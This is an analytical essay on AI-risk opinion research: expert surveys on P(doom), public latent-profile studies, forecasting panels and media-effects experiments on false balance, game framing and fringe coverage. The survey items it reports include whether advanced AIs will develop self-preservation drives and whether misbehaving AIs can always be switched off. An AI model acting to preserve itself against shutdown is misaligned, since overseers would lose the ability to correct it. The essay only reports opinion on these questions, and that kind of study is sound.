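*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the study that comes closest to finding two camps. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

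People with the first viewpoint wanted AGI sooner and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People with the second viewpoint expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and favoured more caution. A scale from slow to fast therefore partly captures how researchers' beliefs fit together.

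The averages look less like a contest, however:

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
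| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first two statements, safety researchers' average scores were far from those of academics and people in industry, who averaged close to the neutral score of 3. This suggests a small, worried group and a much larger one without a strong shared opinion. Across all nine statements, the standard deviations ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, lower than if answers had been spread evenly across the scale. The field therefore can't be concentrated at the two extremes, though it could still be divided more mildly.

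The 77% who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and the 43% who thought such risks were overstated add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it, but people who do so belong to neither camp.

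Field identified the two viewpoints by looking at which beliefs correlated, not by using a statistical method that sorts people into groups. Field's diagram links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, a threshold at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). The survey included at most ten or so safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. Adding them to a pool of conference authors may have made safety beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are among the conference authors alone.

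The viewpoints don't match EA and e/acc well either. Andreessen's insistence that machines work for us resembles the "tool" view, but the founders of e/acc expect artificial minds that compete and may replace us, which is closer to the "agent" view. Many effective altruists working on AI believe something similar to the "agent" view, but a researcher could reach it without having any opinion on charity or future generations.

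Field offers another explanation for the disagreement, which is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always switch AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find a worry implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field randomly assigned respondents short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed.

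Later writers can easily omit these qualifications. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as identifying "two polarized camps" among AI experts, a much stronger claim than correlations among 111 volunteers can support.

### What worries researchers most

A far larger survey found no dominant worry. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies. Its reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final sample was about 4% of those invited. Of that sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

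The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5% and existential risk for 3.4%. Only 1% worried that progress might slow down, the category closest to an accelerationist's fear.

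O'Donovan and colleagues rightly treat UCL's 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But the question was about people's single greatest worry, so it can't show how many others consider existential risk a serious but lesser one. Adding four neighbouring categories (alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment) would bring the total to 12% at most. Karanam, one of the team, goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering that the survey "suggests not". Field's 77% is compatible with UCL's 3%, because someone in the 77% could easily have a different greatest worry.

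UCL's respondents agreed much more about the overall balance. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. When the first results came out in 2025, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) stressed that researchers "do not speak with one voice". The trade publication Tech Brew headlined its article *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). "Split" suggests two halves, which doesn't describe 87% against 9% well. But Tech Brew rightly warned that the survey was conducted before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers may well answer differently now.

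A survey question that offers only two answers can also create two groups. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its study of the future of AI research. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. Respondents who wanted both had to pick one. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The panel wanted to address topics that researchers felt the public debate represented poorly, which may have attracted respondents already irritated by hype.

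### Forecasts and the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest expert figures, which come from a panel surveyed repeatedly over three years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

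| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same expert would therefore sound relaxed or alarmed depending on how fast they expected AI to improve. Two people who seem to belong to opposite camps might give similar estimates for the same future and disagree only about which future is coming. Members of the panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes, disagreed widely about speed in its early rounds.

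Medians can't show whether the experts form two groups. Five experts who answered 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% would have a median of 10%, and so would five who answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 60% and 90%. Participants must also be willing to give numerical estimates for events that may never happen, which some researchers think nobody can do sensibly.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. This gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but it doesn't prove that there are two camps, because the project didn't show how many people hold either view.

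### Hope and fear in the same person

The two-camp framing implies that people who expect great benefits from AI don't also fear it. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard tested a similar claim in 2025, in work that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and compared them with members of the public. They used latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, to study views of AI's risks and benefits.

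| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The positive and sceptical profiles most resemble the two camps, but together they cover only about 30% of either population. The most common profile among scientists combines large perceived risks with large perceived benefits. Many longtermists would fit that profile too, since they fear AI partly because they think a good future with it would be so valuable. The fifth of scientists who fit the positive profile could include accelerationists, but also anyone who likes what AI does for medicine and isn't much worried about its other effects.

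An older survey had a similar result. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely different long-run outcomes were. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), they gave appreciable probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Critics thought the survey attracted unrepresentative respondents. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that those who replied would be more junior or keener to have their voices heard.

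On the other side, PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study in which both experts and ordinary users tended to rate the uses of AI they thought riskier as less beneficial. But this was only a tendency, and the experts in particular rated some uses very highly and others very poorly, so one person could be enthusiastic about AI in hospitals and hostile to it in warfare.

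UCL's question can't show whether people who fear extinction care less about the harm AI is doing now, because respondents could name only one main worry. The 51% who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), or privacy (5% against 2%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The percentages are small, and the answers may come from different people within the group. Still, they suggest that believing AGI is inevitable can lead people towards either supposed camp, and they give no sign that fear of catastrophe reduces concern about privacy.

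### Four kinds of worried American

Americans don't form two camps on AI either, mainly because so few of them are enthusiasts. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed the answers of 5,255 US adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. They applied latent class analysis, a method similar to Bao and colleagues', to nine questions. Six were about concern over particular problems, such as bias, impersonation and job losses, and the others covered excitement, trust and regulation.

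The analysis produced four classes. "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) were typically "very concerned" about all six problems, and people in "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) were "extremely concerned". "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) were mostly "somewhat concerned". Members of the smallest class, "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%), were the least concerned and trusted AI the most, but only 44% of them, or about 5% of all adults, were more excited than concerned. The larger classes may include other enthusiasts, but nothing in these results suggests that half the country is accelerationist.

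Rafe and colleagues say their classes differ in kind and not just in degree, but three of them look very much like steps on a single scale from somewhat to extremely concerned. The statistical fit kept improving as they added classes, up to the maximum of seven they tried, so choosing four was partly a judgement. Some respondents may also have ticked the same column for every question. The results are good evidence against two opposed groups, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four. No question mentioned extinction, so the results can't show who holds the views associated with EA.

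People who worried a lot about one of the six concerns, such as impersonation, usually worried about the others too, including bias and jobs. The most alarmed class also considered speeding and drunk driving worse problems in their neighbourhoods than the other classes did. This suggests that some people are more inclined to worry in general, and that worrying about one danger doesn't make them worry less about another.

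*Whose AI?*, an earlier study of 2,700 Americans by Bao, Krause and colleagues, asked about benefits as well as risks. Rafe and colleagues report that it found five segments in data from 2020: negative (33.3%), ambivalent (28.5%), tepid (24%), ambiguous (7.5%) and indifferent (6.6%). It too found no purely positive group.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), British respondents answered separate questions about uses such as facial recognition, cancer risk assessment and driverless cars, and they too often saw both a benefit and a concern in the same use. A questionnaire that offers only "excited" or "concerned" would hide this. *Local US officials' views* notes that when pollsters add "equally excited and concerned", a substantial share of people choose it.

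If there is a large divide, it is between researchers and everyone else. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share of researchers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) also found a gap, but its experts were much gloomier. In 2025, 83% of its 212 members of the public and 46% of its 76 practitioners saw AI's present effect on society as negative. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their public respondents worked in technology, so neither percentage reliably represents a whole population.

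Even this divide narrows on policy. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that US experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but that both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much. In the four-class study, about two-thirds of people in the two most worried classes thought regulation had not gone far enough.

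### Party affiliation

Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI less than the fights in Washington might suggest. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict people's classes from party, ideology, age, sex, race and several other characteristics. Together, these scored 0.025 on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting) to 1 (perfect prediction). The effects of party and ideology also pointed in different political directions. Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm instead of among the Concerned Pragmatists, but liberals had slightly higher odds than conservatives of the same party. When the researchers analysed the two parties separately, they found nearly the same four classes in each.

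Other surveys agree. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue", though trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which used a panel that ran from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists, but that their opinions of AI scientists were less political. Both national samples are more representative than the surveys of researchers, which depend on whoever answers an email. But both surveys ended before the two AI super PAC networks spent most of their money on the 2026 elections, so a party divide could have developed since.

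## Does two-sided coverage change what audiences believe?

Two-sided coverage can change what people believe, but most experiments have found modest effects, and nearly all the evidence comes from topics other than AI. Researchers have studied three ways this might happen. Reporting a dispute as a game may make audiences more cynical and teach them less about the issue. Quoting one expert from each side may make experts seem more divided than they are. Stories about a polarised society may lead people to overestimate how divided their fellow citizens are.

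### Politics as a game

Most research on the game frame covers elections and party politics. Zoizner's *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021) pooled 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. The studies, which date from 1997 to 2016 according to The Journalist's Resource's *‘Horse race’ reporting of elections can harm voters, candidates, news outlets* (2019), examine reporting on politicians' tactics and poll ratings.

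Zoizner measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Game coverage raised cynicism about politics by 0.32 and lowered knowledge of the issues by 0.31. If cynicism follows a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means that a random person who saw game coverage would be more cynical than a random person who did not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the coverage had no effect. Audiences also thought less of the news items (−0.22), but Zoizner found no evidence that the coverage discouraged people from taking part in politics.

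Lack of space may account for some of the lost knowledge, since a paragraph about who is winning can't also explain a policy. A reader of a story that covered OpenAI only as a contest might remember that Sam Altman beat Helen Toner but not what either of them thought about regulation. The Economist and the Columbia Journalism Review used the game frame in November 2023 but also explained the arguments, so their readers may have missed less.

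The effect on cynicism also varies. *Cynics all around?* (2013) combined an analysis of 48,892 news items with a survey of 22,791 people in 21 countries, who were questioned twice around the 2009 European elections. Strategy news affected cynicism in some countries and not others, and people who were less aware of the campaign became more cynical. Zoizner adds that young people are especially susceptible because they have little experience of politics. Many readers know little about the dispute over AI, which might make them susceptible too, but a study of European elections can't show whether it does.

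Game coverage may even have a benefit. *Strategy News Is Good News* (2021) found that such coverage reduced hostility towards the other party, both in a survey experiment and in an analysis of 415,604 articles from 157 American outlets during the 2016 presidential campaign. This is probably because rivals seem more alike when both are just trying to win. By that logic, a story about two AI super PACs protecting their donors' businesses might make readers cynical about both but less inclined to see either as fanatical. A story about effective altruists and accelerationists could do the reverse, because it attributes the fight to differences in belief.

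### One quotation from each side

In the classic 2004 study of false balance, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analyzed 636 articles about climate change that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Later studies found that about 97% of climate scientists accept that people are causing the warming.

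The Boykoffs measured what newspapers printed but didn't test how it affected readers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this in experiments about films and economics. In three of them, people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. One group also read excerpts from each film's best and worst reviews, and knew that Koehler had chosen those reviews because they were the best and worst.

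The excerpts made people worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The effect was largest when participants had to rate, and therefore read, each excerpt. In that experiment they also thought the critics agreed much less, although they saw the same counts.

The fourth experiment used the votes of a panel of leading American economists. Ninety-three percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, while 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Thirty-eight percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, while 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. Each participant saw the percentages for one of four such statements, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

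The comments reduced how much agreement people saw among economists on the statements that most economists accepted, but barely changed it on the divisive ones. People who read the comments also distinguished less between the two kinds of statement when judging whether economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The difference in perceived agreement was statistically clear (p = 0.001) but modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

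Koehler also asked how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion, a question that helps to show how a pair of quotations can mislead. Suppose 90% of experts support a new rule on AI testing and 10% oppose it, and a newspaper quotes one expert from each side:

- Two experts chosen at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).
- They would disagree, as the two in the newspaper do, only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).
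- A reader who inferred an even split from the quotations would expect two experts to agree only 50% of the time (0.5² + 0.5²).

The quotations might still influence a reader who also knew the true figures. If the reader gave the quotations a third of the weight, they would estimate support for the rule at about 77% (⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 50) and the chance that two experts agree at about 64%. The one-third weight is invented, but Koehler's participants made this kind of error with exact percentages on the screen.

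Telling readers where most experts stand helps counter false balance. In experiments on climate change at Northwestern University (2022), false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus, but a statement emphasising that consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement won't completely remove the effect of false balance.

Koehler recruited participants online for 25 cents each and chose topics that few of them would feel strongly about. Someone with firm opinions about AI might dismiss the expert they disagree with, or rely on the one who agrees with them. The experiments measured what people thought experts believed, and a reader can misjudge expert opinion without changing their own.

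### Stories about a divided public

In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?* (2015), Levendusky and Malhotra randomly assigned 1,587 American adults to read one of three articles, which they said came from USA Today. One described voters as deeply divided, hostile and unwilling to compromise, another described them as moderate, and the third was about a television programme. Participants then gave their own opinions on issues such as capital gains tax and immigration, and guessed the opinions of a typical Democratic voter and a typical Republican voter.

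People who had read about a divided electorate placed the two typical voters further apart than people who had read about a moderate one, but only by 3.6% of the scale, or about a fifth of a point out of a possible six. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The effect was about 6% for capital gains tax and immigration. Both figures come from comparing two articles with opposite messages, so they probably overstate the effect of reading a story about polarisation compared with reading no story.

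The same story made readers' own positions 4.5% less extreme, but it also led them to rate supporters of the other party 3.6 degrees lower on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" and list more things they disliked about that party. Levendusky and Malhotra argue that readers recoil from the extreme people in such stories but assume they are typical of their parties. A follow-up experiment supported this, since readers of the polarised article thought the people in it were more typical of their parties and less like themselves.

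News stories often use individuals to make their point. Nearly 70% of the news articles on polarisation that Levendusky and Malhotra checked did so, and coverage of AI features figures such as Beff Jezos and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers may conclude from such examples that most people who worry about AI want to bomb data centres, and that most AI enthusiasts would welcome machines replacing humanity.

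The evidence on people's own opinions is mixed. A 2014 experiment by Douglas Ahler found that information about a divided electorate made people more extreme. Levendusky and Malhotra point out that Ahler's participants had volunteered for political surveys and received figures directly from the researcher rather than from a news story.

This work is also hard to apply to AI because Democrats and Republicans already belong to a side, whereas most readers are neither effective altruists nor accelerationists and so have no opposing camp to dislike. Two-camp stories are also usually about experts and executives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States in late 2025, so readers might be misled if they assumed that the American public was divided in the same way.

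### Experiments on AI news

The largest experiments on AI narratives tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or benefits), and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

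The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect three or four to look true by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
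|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks and, if anything, made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too. The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. Distraction would produce this effect, and the result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). But Study 3, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate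 than the flat denial in their title.

In every group in Study 3, even the one that read five headlines about the end of the world, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. They measured answers given soon after people read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of coverage do. Participants also rated each kind of risk separately and could raise one score without lowering another, but front pages and legislative timetables have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open whether existential-risk narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself says only that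 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The content of the message may matter as well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions several of them, including the claim that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. But it accepts that some distraction could follow if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms. A two-camp story can have a similar effect without playing anything down if it presents extinction as the thing everyone is arguing about. Hoes and Gilardi did not test such a story. They did not assign any group a mixture of warnings and optimism, or a text about a conflict between the people holding those views.

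Other experiments on AI have also mostly compared positive messages with negative ones:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.
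- *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, found more support for AI among people who read about "social progress" than among people who read about a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.
- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with packets of reading material, one of which, labelled "Doomsday", consists of articles about severe, large-scale risks.
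- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, on 11 March 2026. It examined how people's estimates of the risk shifted, and whether the shift depended on how familiar they already were with the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, so their reactions may not be typical.

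People's opinions about AI therefore respond to what they read, at least briefly. Two-camp stories could plausibly change those opinions too, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. If the effect were about as large as those in Zoizner's meta-analysis (d = 0.3), an experiment with two groups of 175 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect a third of that size would take nearly 1,600 people in each group, still fewer in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their last study.

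### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

Critics of AI coverage sometimes borrow the term "false balance" from climate reporting. The comparison works only where AI experts largely agree. Climate scientists agree on the central fact that people are warming the planet, so giving a denier equal space misrepresents them. AI experts disagree about the risk itself, so giving each side equal space may represent them roughly correctly. If 60% of experts held one view and 40% the other, two chosen at random would agree 52% of the time. A reader who assumed an even split would expect 50%, an error of two percentage points, compared with 32 points in the 90 to 10 example.

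Experts also disagree about which risks deserve attention. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one objected to people ruling it out. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. If everyone had chosen at random, about 12.5% (3 ÷ 24) would have picked each risk, so even the most common choice was only about twice as popular as it would have been by chance.

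Balanced coverage can still mislead on particular questions about AI. In the University College London survey, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. An article that gave one of them the same space as one researcher from the large majority would have the same fault as the old climate stories. Reporters therefore have to find out how experts divide on the exact question they are covering, but for many questions about AI nobody has done a reliable survey.

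Readers would learn less about AI than about climate change, even from a reliable survey of experts. Scientists have already measured warming, but a forecast of what AI will do in 2040 depends on systems nobody has built. It is also less obvious who the experts on AI are. Chip designers, researchers who study how models fail and labour economists all know something relevant to the risks, and polls of these groups could produce very different results.

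Two-camp stories can mislead even when the camps are the same size. Suppose that 10 out of 100 experts think a catastrophe is more likely than not, 10 think it practically impossible, and the other 80 are somewhere in between. A reporter who quotes one person from each end gives equal space to groups of equal size, which isn't false balance. But the article leaves out the 80 experts in the middle, so readers are likely to overestimate how far apart two typical experts are. That mistake is more like the one Levendusky and Malhotra studied than the one in the climate stories.

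Quoting two people with moderate views would create the opposite problem. In two of the film experiments, Koehler showed another group two moderate excerpts, labelled as typical, instead of the best and worst reviews. In the experiment that asked how much the critics agreed, this group perceived more agreement than people who had seen only the counts. A reporter who quotes two moderately worried researchers may likewise leave readers unaware that some other researchers expect a catastrophe and others think the idea absurd.

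## Can heavy coverage make a fringe movement more influential?

Heavy coverage, even if mostly hostile, can make a fringe movement more influential, but the effects researchers have found are either small or hard to separate from other causes. The main studies cover anti-Muslim organisations in the United States, a British party that wanted to leave the European Union, the American student left of the 1960s and far-right groups online. None is about AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had rich supporters before the press profiled it, so coverage can't be what won them over. Effective altruism (EA) got some of its heaviest coverage because of a fraud, and by several measures it then shrank.

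### How coverage can help or harm

News coverage can bring a movement recruits, because some readers learn that others share their views. It can also bring money, since donors are more likely to return a call from a group they have read about. Politicians and executives may become allies once the group seems important. Coverage can make the group a recognised party to a dispute, so that television producers call its spokesman whenever the subject comes up. It can also spread the group's vocabulary. An official who calls somebody a "doomer" has adopted the accelerationists' way of classifying people, perhaps without knowing its origin.

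Even unfavourable coverage can help a fringe movement, because a profile that ridicules it still tells sympathetic readers where to find it. But ridicule also puts off possible recruits, scrutiny can expose a dishonest founder or a bad argument, and respectable allies may leave when the association starts to harm their reputations.

Which effect is larger depends partly on whose support the movement needs. A political party can't win if most voters find it ridiculous, but a movement that wants to persuade a few dozen investors can survive even if almost everyone else despises it.

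### Press releases about Muslims

Most research on how campaigners influence the news had looked at organisations that succeeded, which makes it hard to tell whether having a mainstream message was a cause or a result of their success. *The Fringe Effect* (2012), by the sociologist Bail, avoided this problem by including organisations that had little or no impact. Bail used plagiarism detection software, which finds passages that two texts share, to compare 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 organisations with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008.

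After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most of the organisations described Muslims favourably, but a fringe of anti-Muslim groups dominated the news with displays of fear and anger. Bail argues that this attention pulled the mainstream towards the fringe, changing which organisations worked together and what was considered normal to say about Islam.

Bail told his university, UNC-Chapel Hill, that coverage had also given the fringe groups a chance to raise funds and build networks among elite conservatives. The groups became established enough to portray mainstream Muslim organisations as radical. A Boston Review article on Bail's later book attributes the attention partly to journalists competing for sound bites.

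The study is good evidence that the news can over-represent an unusual, emotional message, but weaker evidence that coverage produced the money and the allies. A group with rich backers can hire better press officers and also meet more influential people, so the backers could explain the coverage as well as the money and allies. Matching press releases to news stories also has limits, because a reporter might quote a release in order to condemn it.

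Fear and anger are easy to find on both sides of the AI debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that everyone could die, and Marc Andreessen has called slowing AI a form of murder. If Bail's theory is right, both men should get more attention than a researcher with a measured view of chatbot errors.

### Which came first, the articles or the votes?

The UK Independence Party (UKIP), founded in 1993, campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Critics said the media gave it too much attention. The BBC and the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, replied that the amount of coverage reflected the party's support. Murphy and Devine (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, tested both claims by matching 65,416 newspaper articles with opinion polls from January 2004 to April 2017.

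Coverage and support tended to rise together, which fits either claim. To separate them, Murphy and Devine used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each month's change in one series from earlier changes in both. Leaving out the terms for elections and the long-run trend, the equations are:

ΔSₜ = c₁ + a₁ΔAₜ₋₁ + a₂ΔAₜ₋₂ + a₃ΔAₜ₋₃ + b₁ΔSₜ₋₁ + b₂ΔSₜ₋₂ + b₃ΔSₜ₋₃ + uₜ

ΔAₜ = c₂ + d₁ΔSₜ₋₁ + d₂ΔSₜ₋₂ + d₃ΔSₜ₋₃ + e₁ΔAₜ₋₁ + e₂ΔAₜ₋₂ + e₃ΔAₜ₋₃ + vₜ

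S is the logarithm of UKIP's support in the polls, A is the logarithm of the number of articles, and Δ means the change since the previous month. The b and e terms account for each series' own recent history, while u and v are the changes the equations don't predict. The a terms should be positive if coverage raises later support, and the d terms should be positive if support raises later coverage.

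| | Articles predicting later support (a) | Support predicting later articles (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | 0.100 | −0.037 |
| Two months earlier | 0.083 | −0.120 |
| Three months earlier | 0.085 | −0.160 |
| p-value for all three together | 0.032 | 0.71 |

Because the series are logarithms, the first figure means that a 10% rise in articles came before a rise of about 1% in the party's support, for example from 10% of voters to 10.1%. The last row reports a Granger causality test of whether past values of one series help predict the other. Past coverage helped predict support, but not the reverse.

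"Granger causality" is a misleading name, because something can predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The main alternative explanation here is a third factor that affects newspapers first and voters later. Britain lifted work restrictions on Romanians and Bulgarians in January 2014, and the months of argument beforehand could have produced articles about UKIP and then, separately, votes for it. The researchers checked whether this and some other events changed their results, and controlled for unemployment and concern about immigration, but nobody can list every such factor.

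The equations also can't separate cause from effect within a single month, and there were strong signs that coverage and support moved together that quickly. Murphy and Devine repeated the analysis with weekly data and got much the same result. But an editor can respond to a poll within hours, and weekly data can't separate cause from effect over periods that short.

Even if the whole relationship is causal, it is small. Murphy and Devine estimate that one of the largest surges on record, 1,847 extra articles in a month, would raise support by about one percentage point. This figure is rough because they calculate the surge as 35% growth by comparing it with the busiest month in the data, while their equations measure growth from the previous month. They also apply the result to UKIP's peak support of 16%. At 8% support, the same growth would add only half a point. Gulf Times' *Media coverage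 of Ukip helped to increase its support* quotes Murphy as saying that the relationship does not make coverage the main driver of the party's support "by any stretch".

The party's history doesn't always fit the equations. Between July and August 2013, monthly coverage rose from 613 articles to 1,154, but support kept falling until November. Murphy and Devine suggest that the extra coverage may have kept support from falling further. That is possible, but a theory that can explain both a rise and a fall in support is hard to test with one example.

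Deacon and Wring (2016), in *The UK Independence Party, populism and the British news media*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing the growth in coverage mainly to UKIP's success at elections and to changes in how the party and its opponents dealt with the press. In Murphy and Devine's equations, the month of a European election had about four times as many articles as would otherwise be expected (e^1.4 ≈ 4.1). Elections could therefore have prompted coverage that later added a little support, which would reconcile the two studies. But better results didn't always bring more coverage. UKIP got 829 articles in the month of the 2004 European election, when it came third, and 320 in the month of the 2009 election, when it came second.

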